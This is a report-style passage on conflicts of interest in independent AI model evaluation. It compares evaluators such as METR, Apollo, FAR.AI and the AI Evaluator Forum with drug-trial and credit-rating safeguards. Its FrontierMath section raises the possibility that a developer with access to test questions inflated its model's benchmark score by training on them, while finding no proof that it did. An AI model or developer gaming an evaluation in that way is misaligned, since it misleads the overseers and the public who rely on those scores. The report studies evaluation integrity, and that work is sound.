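This weakness arose partly because the committees were designed for trials whose sponsor had no product to sell. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute recommended them in 1967 for large government-funded trials. Companies began using them more widely in the 1990s and, as sponsors, chose the members. Having a public body appoint the members would restore some of the original separation from commercial interests. However, the FDA warns that too strict a definition of independence could exclude the researchers who know most about the subject, since they have probably worked with others in their field.

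The current rules leave companies a good deal of freedom. FDA regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, although the agency strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness. The agency's 2024 draft guidance would replace its 2006 guidance, and neither is legally binding. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) confirms that the 2024 version was still a draft at the end of July 2026, and the FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents*, which runs to August, lists no final version.

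An AI evaluator could adopt the closed session by running its tests and writing its conclusions before showing the developer any results, under rules both sides had agreed in advance. This would prevent the developer from influencing borderline judgments, but also from pointing out mistakes until it saw the results.

### Trial registration and its effects

Researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database before it starts and stating its main outcome, so that others can see if the trial goes unpublished or the outcome is changed. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2005 the journal editors' committee began to require that trials published in its journals be registered before the first patient was enrolled. A 2007 US law added a requirement to report the results of many trials.

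*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

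Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparison treatments were probably not the reason. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success.

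Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot show that registration caused the drop. Every registered trial was also a later trial, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin's list shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials began before 2000, when the registry opened. The researchers on those 18 trials may have declared an outcome before seeing the results, but they did not register it before starting. The findings may also not apply to trials that a company controls, because these trials were publicly funded, although companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later ones.

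*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of similar treatments within the same medical reviews. Trials without advance registration tended to show larger benefits. The ratio of the two groups' odds ratios was 0.81, where a figure below 1 means larger benefits without advance registration, but the confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.02 just includes no difference. Industry trials are more likely to comply with registration rules and to report favourable results, so the comparison may understate the effect of registration.

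Two studies of psychiatric drugs are also encouraging. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005 and among registered trials, although the difference for registered trials was significant only at the 10 percent level. Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison of journal articles with the FDA's files for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11 to 47 percent. Published articles overstated the drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as before, and the gap disappeared when the analysis covered only clearly approved doses.

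Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Together, the four studies make it likely that registration reduces selective reporting, but they do not establish by how much.

Weak enforcement limits what registration can do. Only 52 percent of the trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that started in July 2005 or later were registered in advance. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that researchers often changed a registered outcome after the trial had started or finished. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of trials complied with the US reporting law and that nobody had yet paid a fine. By the time of Turner's update, uncollected fines had passed $5 billion.

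Under Registered Reports, a stricter form of preregistration, a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few of the leading medical ones did. AI evaluators and developers could similarly list each planned evaluation and promise to publish the results, whatever they are. Readers could then see which reports were missing, although the developer would still decide whether to allow the next evaluation.

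Disclosure is the other common remedy. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, authors should declare conflicts of interest and any steps taken to limit their influence. Evidence on how doctors respond to disclosure is mixed. Oostrom cites an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues in which doctors trusted company-funded trials less. But *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures greatly affected the doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

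### User fees for FDA review

Drug companies also help fund the regulator that judges their trials. Since 1992, they have paid the FDA a fee to review most new drug applications. In 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was more than $4 million. These fees and annual fees on approved drugs cover more than half of the agency's budget for regulating medicines. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates these commitments with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years.

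Critics argue that this encourages the FDA to treat companies as customers and that deadlines may push reviewers to approve a drug before they have settled their doubts. Supporters reply that the fees pay for more reviewers and ended long delays that kept useful drugs from patients. They add that the FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug.

The FDA's fees avoid two of the main problems with credit ratings. A company owes the same amount whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient American regulator. A favour to one company would therefore bring the agency little financial benefit. The agency still depends on the industry as a whole, and replacing all its reviewers would not change that. Any resulting bias would probably affect the agency's general speed and standards more than its decisions about particular companies, so it would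 be harder to detect by comparing companies.

### Differences between drug trials and AI evaluations

The FDA's files allowed researchers to count the unpublished antidepressant trials. AI evaluation has no comparable archive of every test a developer has run or commissioned, so outsiders can't tell whether the published reports are typical. Registering tests would help to create such an archive. Journals and regulators could insist on registration in medicine because companies needed publication or approval, but an AI developer that needs neither could refuse.

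Drugs are also more stable than AI models. A tablet stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may update a model several times a year, and the model's abilities can depend on the tools and instructions testers give it. Evaluators need to look for dangers that nobody predicted, so a rule that allowed only registered tests would make evaluations worse. They could instead register their main tests and pass marks in advance and clearly label the rest as exploratory.

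The most important difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is the result the sponsor wants. A drug company usually wants its trial to detect a benefit, which careless work can miss. An AI developer usually wants its evaluator to find no dangerous ability, and a short or half-hearted search makes that result more likely. The closer medical comparison is therefore the search for a drug's harmful effects, where the evidence on sponsorship is much weaker. The Cochrane review could combine only four papers on this question. It estimated that sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be a large bias, no bias or a bias in the opposite direction.

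## The conflict rules that AI evaluators have written

AI evaluators have largely written their own conflict rules, whereas journals and governments imposed most of those in medicine and credit ratings. Apollo Research published its norms in November 2025. Eight days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released a standard meant for the whole field. These documents contain the usual case-level rules about shares and second jobs, and some structural rules that limit what the organisation itself may accept.

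### Rules about the evaluator's income

METR accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most advanced models) and none made at those employees' direction. Without the second restriction, an employee could give money to a charitable fund and advise it to pass the money on to METR. The rule is structural because it limits METR's income regardless of who works there. Its wording covers only employees, however, so a former employee who still owns shares in a developer seems free to donate. METR can also still accept free model use, which supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

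METR makes a general promise to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose, in its report on the company, any that remain. It publishes a fuller policy separately. Putting mitigation first is sensible because the coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure alone can make advice worse. Mitigation will be hard when recusing someone would leave the team without its only expert on a subject.

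Apollo, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks for market value from the organisations it works for. To limit the resulting conflict, it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome of its work. It accepts evaluation fees from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, but not grants or investments. If the rule covered only current evaluations, a developer could make a generous donation just before its first contract.

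An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on its findings can still hope for another contract. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator a fixed $400,000 to test each of three models a year. The first report can't change the first fee, but it could put the remaining $800,000 at risk. Apollo's published norms don't limit how much of its income may come from one developer.

In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid testing, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10 percent of its total annual revenue. The cap covers all developers together, unlike the American 10 percent rule for rating agencies, which applies to each client separately. If FAR.AI had $20 million in revenue, four developers paying equal amounts could provide at most $500,000 each, so losing one would cost it at most 2.5 percent of its revenue.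 FAR.AI also promises to disclose the share of revenue that comes from consulting for developers, so outsiders can check whether it keeps to the cap.

Even with the cap, FAR.AI does not fully control what it publishes. Confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models. It does insist on a right to publish insights that contain no confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It will delay publication to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a security flaw before the developer fixes it, but not to protect a company from competitors.

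Few evaluators could copy the cap unless donors or governments provided the other 90 percent. Money is also only part of the problem. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms of an evaluation whether they commission and pay for it or only agree to it. A developer can therefore still decide what the evaluator may see, whether the evaluator refuses company money, as METR does, or charges market rates, as Apollo does.

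### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The Forum has twelve member organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, describes many of them as closely tied to the AI industry. Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum, gives the standard's full name in *Governance* as *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR completed the AEF-1 checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

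AEF-1 has one structural clause, section 2.2, which bars the company that provides the AI system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 deals mainly with disclosure and requires the evaluator to report potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 covers only the company under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking section 2.2. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding but would not forbid it.

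This gap matters because a rival's money can also distort results, as the drug trials showed. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an AI company that became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the tie deserves scrutiny but doesn't show that an evaluation was biased.

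The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. They count a panellist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. The panellist may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum could fix most of the gap in its own rule by adding a few words, since its question about employment already mentions the provider's "direct competitors".

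Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with developers using future access as leverage over current evaluations. Any standard that evaluators write for themselves has this limit because, although they can promise to disclose their dependence on a developer, only the developer can promise them further access.

More broadly, Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest. The standard is about 19 pages long and has 39 references, nearly all about AI, while the medical journal editors' conflict policy is about a page long. The criticism of particular clauses is persuasive, but the examples do not fully support Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured". They show ties between evaluators and developers, but do not show that any tie changed a finding.

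### Former employers

One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. Someone who left the provider last month, or has just finished a consulting contract there, can truthfully answer no. For instance, one contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left the company, and Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention this.

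The general duty in section 2.4 might still cover a recent job, since it applies to any relevant potential conflict. But evaluators would have to recognise the conflict themselves, without a specific question to prompt them. Scientific journals usually ask about interests within a set period. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submitted the article.

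Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. This rule would not cover a former employee who has sold all their shares but still has close friends at the company, or who designed the safeguard that Apollo is testing. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would cover such a person for a time. FAR.AI's published policy has no rules about staff members' shares, relatives or former employers.

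### Shares and unvested equity

AI developers often pay their staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes fully the employee's own, in stages over several years. Suppose a researcher receives an $800,000 grant that vests evenly over four years, then leaves for an evaluator after two and a half. The researcher would typically keep $500,000 and lose the unvested $300,000.

Vested equity is an ordinary financial interest, but it may be hard to sell if the developer is privately owned and restricts sales. Divestment could then require the cooperation of the company being evaluated, so recusal is safer. Unvested equity is more of a problem when someone is on leave from a developer or has accepted a job there, because its value may depend on staying on good terms with the developer.

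Apollo's published norms do not define "financial interest" or mention unvested equity. They also set no minimum value, so it is unclear whether a small holding through an investment fund would count. A simple definition that covers vested and unvested shares, options, and any promise of future equity would help.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no equity in the company they audit. This rule is clearer than a duty to manage conflicts, and it applies to the person with the most influence over the conclusion. But it would not cover a junior tester who decides when to stop trying to break a safeguard, so it would work best alongside a recusal rule like Apollo's for the rest of the team.

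### Relatives

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before assessing the company. He no longer owns the shares, but his family still has a financial interest in the company, and no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal it.

Employees of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, like other federal employees, face a firmer rule under a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. The statute generally bars them from working on a particular matter in which they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies.

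Even this law would not automatically count the sister's shares. Extending the rule to every relative would be intrusive, and many people don't know what their siblings own. A more practical rule would cover interests that the evaluator knows about, and would treat shares given away shortly before an evaluation as if the evaluator still owned them.

### Later jobs

A possible future job may influence an evaluator more than a past one, because the developer can still withdraw the offer. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company. The answer to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment was still an accurate "No".

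Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment. The wider commitment to disclosure therefore worked in this case, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed the conflict. The US statute is stricter about job negotiations because it treats a prospective employer's financial interest as the employee's own, so a federal employee in the same position would normally have had to step aside.

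None of Apollo's four published norms covers jobs that staff take after an evaluation. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can require civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute, to get approval for outside jobs they take soon after leaving. Brundage and colleagues' waiting period would serve a similar purpose for private evaluators.

Kempf's findings about Moody's analysts suggest keeping such a waiting period narrow. An evaluator could bar staff from joining a developer they had assessed in the past year but let them join others. It could also adopt the look-back review used in credit ratings and have someone else re-examine a departing tester's recent work on the new employer's models.

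### Conditions for embedded evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators. The Forum then published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, all signing in a personal capacity. Most of the letter's conditions are ones developers should meet, so it can address pressures that an evaluator's own policy can't.

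The signatories argue that developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The condition about other business would exclude the kind of consulting work associated with higher credit ratings in India, but would still allow a developer to pay for the evaluation itself. The letter does not define "significant", and it is unclear whether free computing from a developer for an evaluator's own research would count as commercial business.

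The letter also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. Developers could remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These exceptions can cover a lot of material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that its evidence had gaps, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

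The condition most relevant to structural dependence is protection from retaliation. The signatories want reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions. In the earlier access model, this would reduce what an evaluator stands to lose by publishing a harsh report. But the letter contains no explicit promise of access to the next model. A developer could decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason, and the evaluator would struggle to prove retaliation.

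Other conditions would make that threat less effective. Developers would embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements and speak directly to the company's board. It would then be harder for a lenient evaluator to hide another's findings. Embedded evaluators would also get the same level of access as senior employees doing similar risk assessments. The letter is not binding, but its signatories want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable.

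| Rule | Channel and type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR: no donations from frontier AI company employees or at their direction | Money, structural | Free model use; gifts from former employees who kept their shares |
| Apollo Research: no pay contingent on results and no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Money, structural | The hope of another contract; reliance on one large client |
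| Apollo Research: recusal for a financial interest | Staff, case-level | Past jobs and friendships; the definition of a financial interest |
| FAR.AI: at most 10 percent of revenue from for-profit developers | Money, structural | Access; silence about tests of unreleased models |
| AEF-1, section 2.2: no control by the provider, as quoted by Bak-Coleman | Money and governance, structural | Control by a competitor |
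| AEF-1, section 2.4(5): disclosure of simultaneous employment, as quoted by Bak-Coleman | Staff, case-level | Recent jobs, finished consulting work and job offers |
| Brundage and colleagues: no equity for lead auditors | Staff, case-level | Shares held by the rest of the team |
| AI Evaluator Forum: no ownership, contingent pay or other significant business | Money and governance, structural | Fees for the evaluation itself; the meaning of "significant" |
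| AI Evaluator Forum: protection from retaliation | Money and access, structural | A developer's unexplained refusal to renew access |

### The case for rules about individuals

Case-level rules have a practical advantage over most structural reforms, because an evaluator can adopt them immediately without anyone's permission. Guaranteed access requires the developer's consent and independent funding requires a donor or a government, while a recusal rule requires only a manager who will enforce it. If a team of ten spends four weeks on an evaluation, recusing one member removes four of the 40 person-weeks, and that person can spend the time testing another company's model.

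These rules also keep scarce experts in the field. Brundage and colleagues want the number of organisations able to audit AI developers to grow quickly without losing quality, which would be difficult if evaluators refused to hire anyone who had worked at a developer. Partial recusal, as in the heart associations' rule, keeps a former employee's knowledge available to the team. If no colleague has the skills to replace a recused evaluator, the organisation could bring in someone from outside through subcontracting or a consortium, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for teams that lack expertise.

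Personal conflicts can also be larger than institutional ones. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer that would quadruple his salary and replace the equity he gave up. The offer could easily matter more to him than whether his organisation gets access to another model. Fixing the organisation's funding would not remove this temptation.

The main danger is that a completed checklist may reassure readers and evaluators more than it should, which is a reason to ask better questions. The Forum could ask about the past four years instead of the present day, and add questions about discussions about jobs and control by competitors. It would not need a developer's agreement to make these changes.

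Enforcement is harder because evaluators largely judge their own compliance. Publishing the rules helps because outsiders can compare them with what the organisation does. Bak-Coleman did this using personal websites, company announcements and METR's disclosures, but private shareholdings rarely appear in such sources. An evaluator could keep a confidential register of its staff's interests and pay an outside accountant to compare it with the list of people who worked on each report.

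## Money, staff and shared research agendas in AI evaluation

An evaluator's written policy lists what it has promised to refuse, but not where its money and staff come from. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluator and funders behind each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Developers ran 68 percent of these evaluations internally. The outside evaluators were few, often appeared on several developers' cards, and in some cases took money from the developers they helped to evaluate. Their funding came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The data include only what evaluators and funders disclose.

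### Donations, fees and taxes

METR gets most of its income from donations. It says its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator, gives METR money too. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to influence METR by threatening to withdraw funding, but the list of donors doesn't include amounts, so one could still give much more than the rest.

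METR no longer accepts donations from AI developers' employees. It used to accept them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Some of this money could still reach METR through pooled funds, which collect gifts from many donors and let a manager choose the recipients. METR receives grants from two organisations that run such funds, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund and its manager then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift and would have little influence over METR. This gap is therefore fairly harmless while many people contribute to the fund, but it would matter more if most of the fund's money came from one company's staff.

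Developers also give METR free tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which they normally charge for by the million. METR calls the amount significant but does not give its dollar value. Publishing that value would make it much easier to judge how dependent METR is on the gift. Suppose METR's budget is $30 million a year. If the tokens would cost $3 million a year, donors could replace the gift by giving a tenth more. If they would cost $30 million, METR would have to double its fundraising or drop much of its research.

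Of the four main evaluators, Apollo is the most like a credit rating agency because it charges developers for evaluations. It also offers a monitoring product. Selling the product to ordinary businesses would make Apollo less reliant on evaluation fees. Selling it to a developer that Apollo evaluates would create a second commercial tie, like the consulting contracts that were associated with higher credit ratings in India. It could also give Apollo an interest in finding that monitoring works.

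Taxes pay for the British and American government institutes, so a developer cannot cut their budgets. A government may still want developers to invest in its country, which gives it a different reason to stay on good terms with them.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. It contained very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch did not say so at the time. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper the same day.

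Epoch's partnership with OpenAI became widely known only in January 2025, when critics drew attention to it online. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Epoch held back a set of problems, but OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

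This access was a bigger problem than the money. A developer that has seen the questions can raise its model's score by training on them, even if the organisation that wrote the test is honest. A small set of questions that the developer has not seen provides only a weak check. If a model can answer 25 percent of such questions correctly, its score on 50 of them will usually fall between about 13 and 37 percent. The check could therefore detect a large boost from training on the other questions but miss a modest one.

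In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, and it scored about 10 percent. The model, its computing budget and the set of problems all differed from those in the December test, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch concealed a relevant tie from its contributors and readers, but these events don't show that the tie produced a false score.

Epoch AI still works for OpenAI but now discloses this. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI as a client for developing FrontierMath and for two further projects in 2026: an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for verifying answers to open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients. Epoch promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.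 It may leave contracts under $30,000 off the list and does not give amounts for the others, so readers can't tell what share of its income comes from OpenAI.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that these would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most, giving it more money to spend when needed. Because the organisation itself owns the stocks, selling them would remove the conflict, but recusing a researcher would not. The stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, and one benchmark result would probably have little effect on their value.

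### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Epoch depends far more on one donor than on any stock. Its published donations of $70,000 or more total about $50 million, and roughly 96 percent of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's main funder is Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also supported Apollo in its early days.

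*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, traces the links between this money and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The article criticises the lack of any mechanism to prevent Karnofsky's job from influencing grants, though it found no evidence that this had happened.

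The article's account of these relationships is more reliable than its figures. It gives $336 million as the amount Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety research since 2017, and later as the amount it has given to all causes since 2011. The two descriptions can't both be right. The article also describes a pledge worth up to $37.8 billion as about seven times that amount, but $37.8 billion is more than 100 times $336 million.

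The article's most detailed case is SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

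The lower scores are evidence against simple favouritism, as the article acknowledges. Anthropic's first place is not evidence of bias either, because its practices may be better. A second team with no ties to Anthropic could score the same companies on SaferAI's 65 published criteria. If that team repeatedly gave Anthropic a lower score than SaferAI did but agreed with SaferAI about the other companies, the case for bias would be much stronger.

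According to the article, METR chose to diversify away from this funding source. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR's current donor list mostly supports this account, but includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. METR's rule excludes donations from employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors in those companies. An investor may own far more of a company than most of its employees do, so the rule could reasonably cover both.

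Relying on a few donors also makes an organisation's income unstable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Its filing doesn't explain the drop, but American charities often record multi-year grants as revenue in the year they are promised, so the drop was probably less serious than it looks. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years. But an organisation in this position needs its next large grant, and its staff may hesitate to publish something that would annoy the few people who could provide it.

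Anthropic's staff may soon become major donors to AI safety. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, a pledge estimated at $37.8 billion. If only 1 percent of that went to AI safety research, the field would receive $378 million. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its supporters prioritise risks from AI.

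The essay describes a cycle that requires no conspiracy, in which effective altruists take jobs at AI companies, become rich and donate through the movement's usual foundations. Organisations then find it easier to raise money if their conclusions are compatible with the companies' survival. This is plausible, but the opposite could also happen, since people who donate because they fear AI may prefer a harsh evaluator.

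Bak-Coleman also expects the reply that some wealthy donors have already moved their AI company shares into charitable vehicles. This removes the donor's personal profit. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares can make larger grants if the share price stays high, so it has its own financial interest until it sells them.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture, a large consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Its staff would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.

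Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Anthropic's investment is not equivalent to a $1 billion fee to Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7 percent in extended trading after the announcement.

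Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled or government source, but that neither existed yet. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had set a date for ending direct payment or put its contribution under someone else's control.

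Accenture and Anthropic already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also markets Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture buys Claude, helps sell it to other businesses and evaluates its safety. It could therefore lose consulting work by finding that Claude was dangerous, even if Anthropic paid the evaluation fee in full.

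The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day of the announcement. The letter rules out "significant" other business, and a joint business group and tens of thousands of trained staff would meet most definitions of that term. Accenture could not satisfy this condition by recusing a few employees, because the commercial relationship belongs to the company.

Accenture's size offers some protection against financial dependence on Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only 0.3 percent, far below the 10 percent limit for American rating agencies. Accenture could also sell a competitor's models if Claude lost favour. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. But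 the OpenAI partnership could also bias Accenture's comparisons between the two developers. And Faculty's managers may depend heavily on the Anthropic contract even though Accenture as a whole does not, just as a partner in a large audit firm may depend on one client for their career.

The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defined independence more precisely, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial test, but whether Faculty does is less clear. The definition would be easier to apply if it capped the share of revenue that the evaluator and the unit doing the work could each get from the developer.

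Anthropic is also working with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with other organisations. If METR and Accenture examined the same safeguard separately and recorded their conclusions before comparing them, a consistent difference could provide evidence about whether Accenture's commercial ties affect its findings. It could also reflect a difference in skill, so they would need to repeat the comparison on several safeguards.

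### Movement between developers and evaluators

Many senior evaluators have worked for developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the UK AI Security Institute, chief technology officer Jade Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team, and chief scientist Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Page Hedley, who co-founded the evaluation organisation Guidelight, was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

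More junior staff have made similar moves. Tom Cunningham, the METR contributor whose recent job was missing from the *Frontier Risk Report*'s checklist, had come from OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR.

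People also move between AI companies, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research organisation that METR later split from, became head of safety at the US government's AI institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Goodfire, Apollo and METR are three of the four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026.

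These examples show that movement in both directions is common among prominent people, but not what proportion of evaluators move or how soon. They may also exaggerate the flow from developers to evaluators, because evaluators often publish staff lists and biographies that make it easy to identify someone who came from OpenAI. A tester who leaves quietly for a developer is harder to notice. Evaluators could fix this by publishing yearly totals of staff who joined from developers and staff who left for them, without naming anyone.

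Barnes's case also shows why selling shares can be difficult. Barnes wanted to sell OpenAI equity earlier but could do so only when the company allowed sales, and OpenAI did not permit Barnes to donate the equity or give it to another employee. Barnes had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80 percent of it, which greatly reduced the personal financial interest but did not remove it.

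METR competes with developers for staff because people who could work at a developer are the most likely to understand the details of how developers train models and build safeguards. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on these details. METR says hiring is the main limit on its growth, and that developers' rapidly rising pay makes hiring harder.

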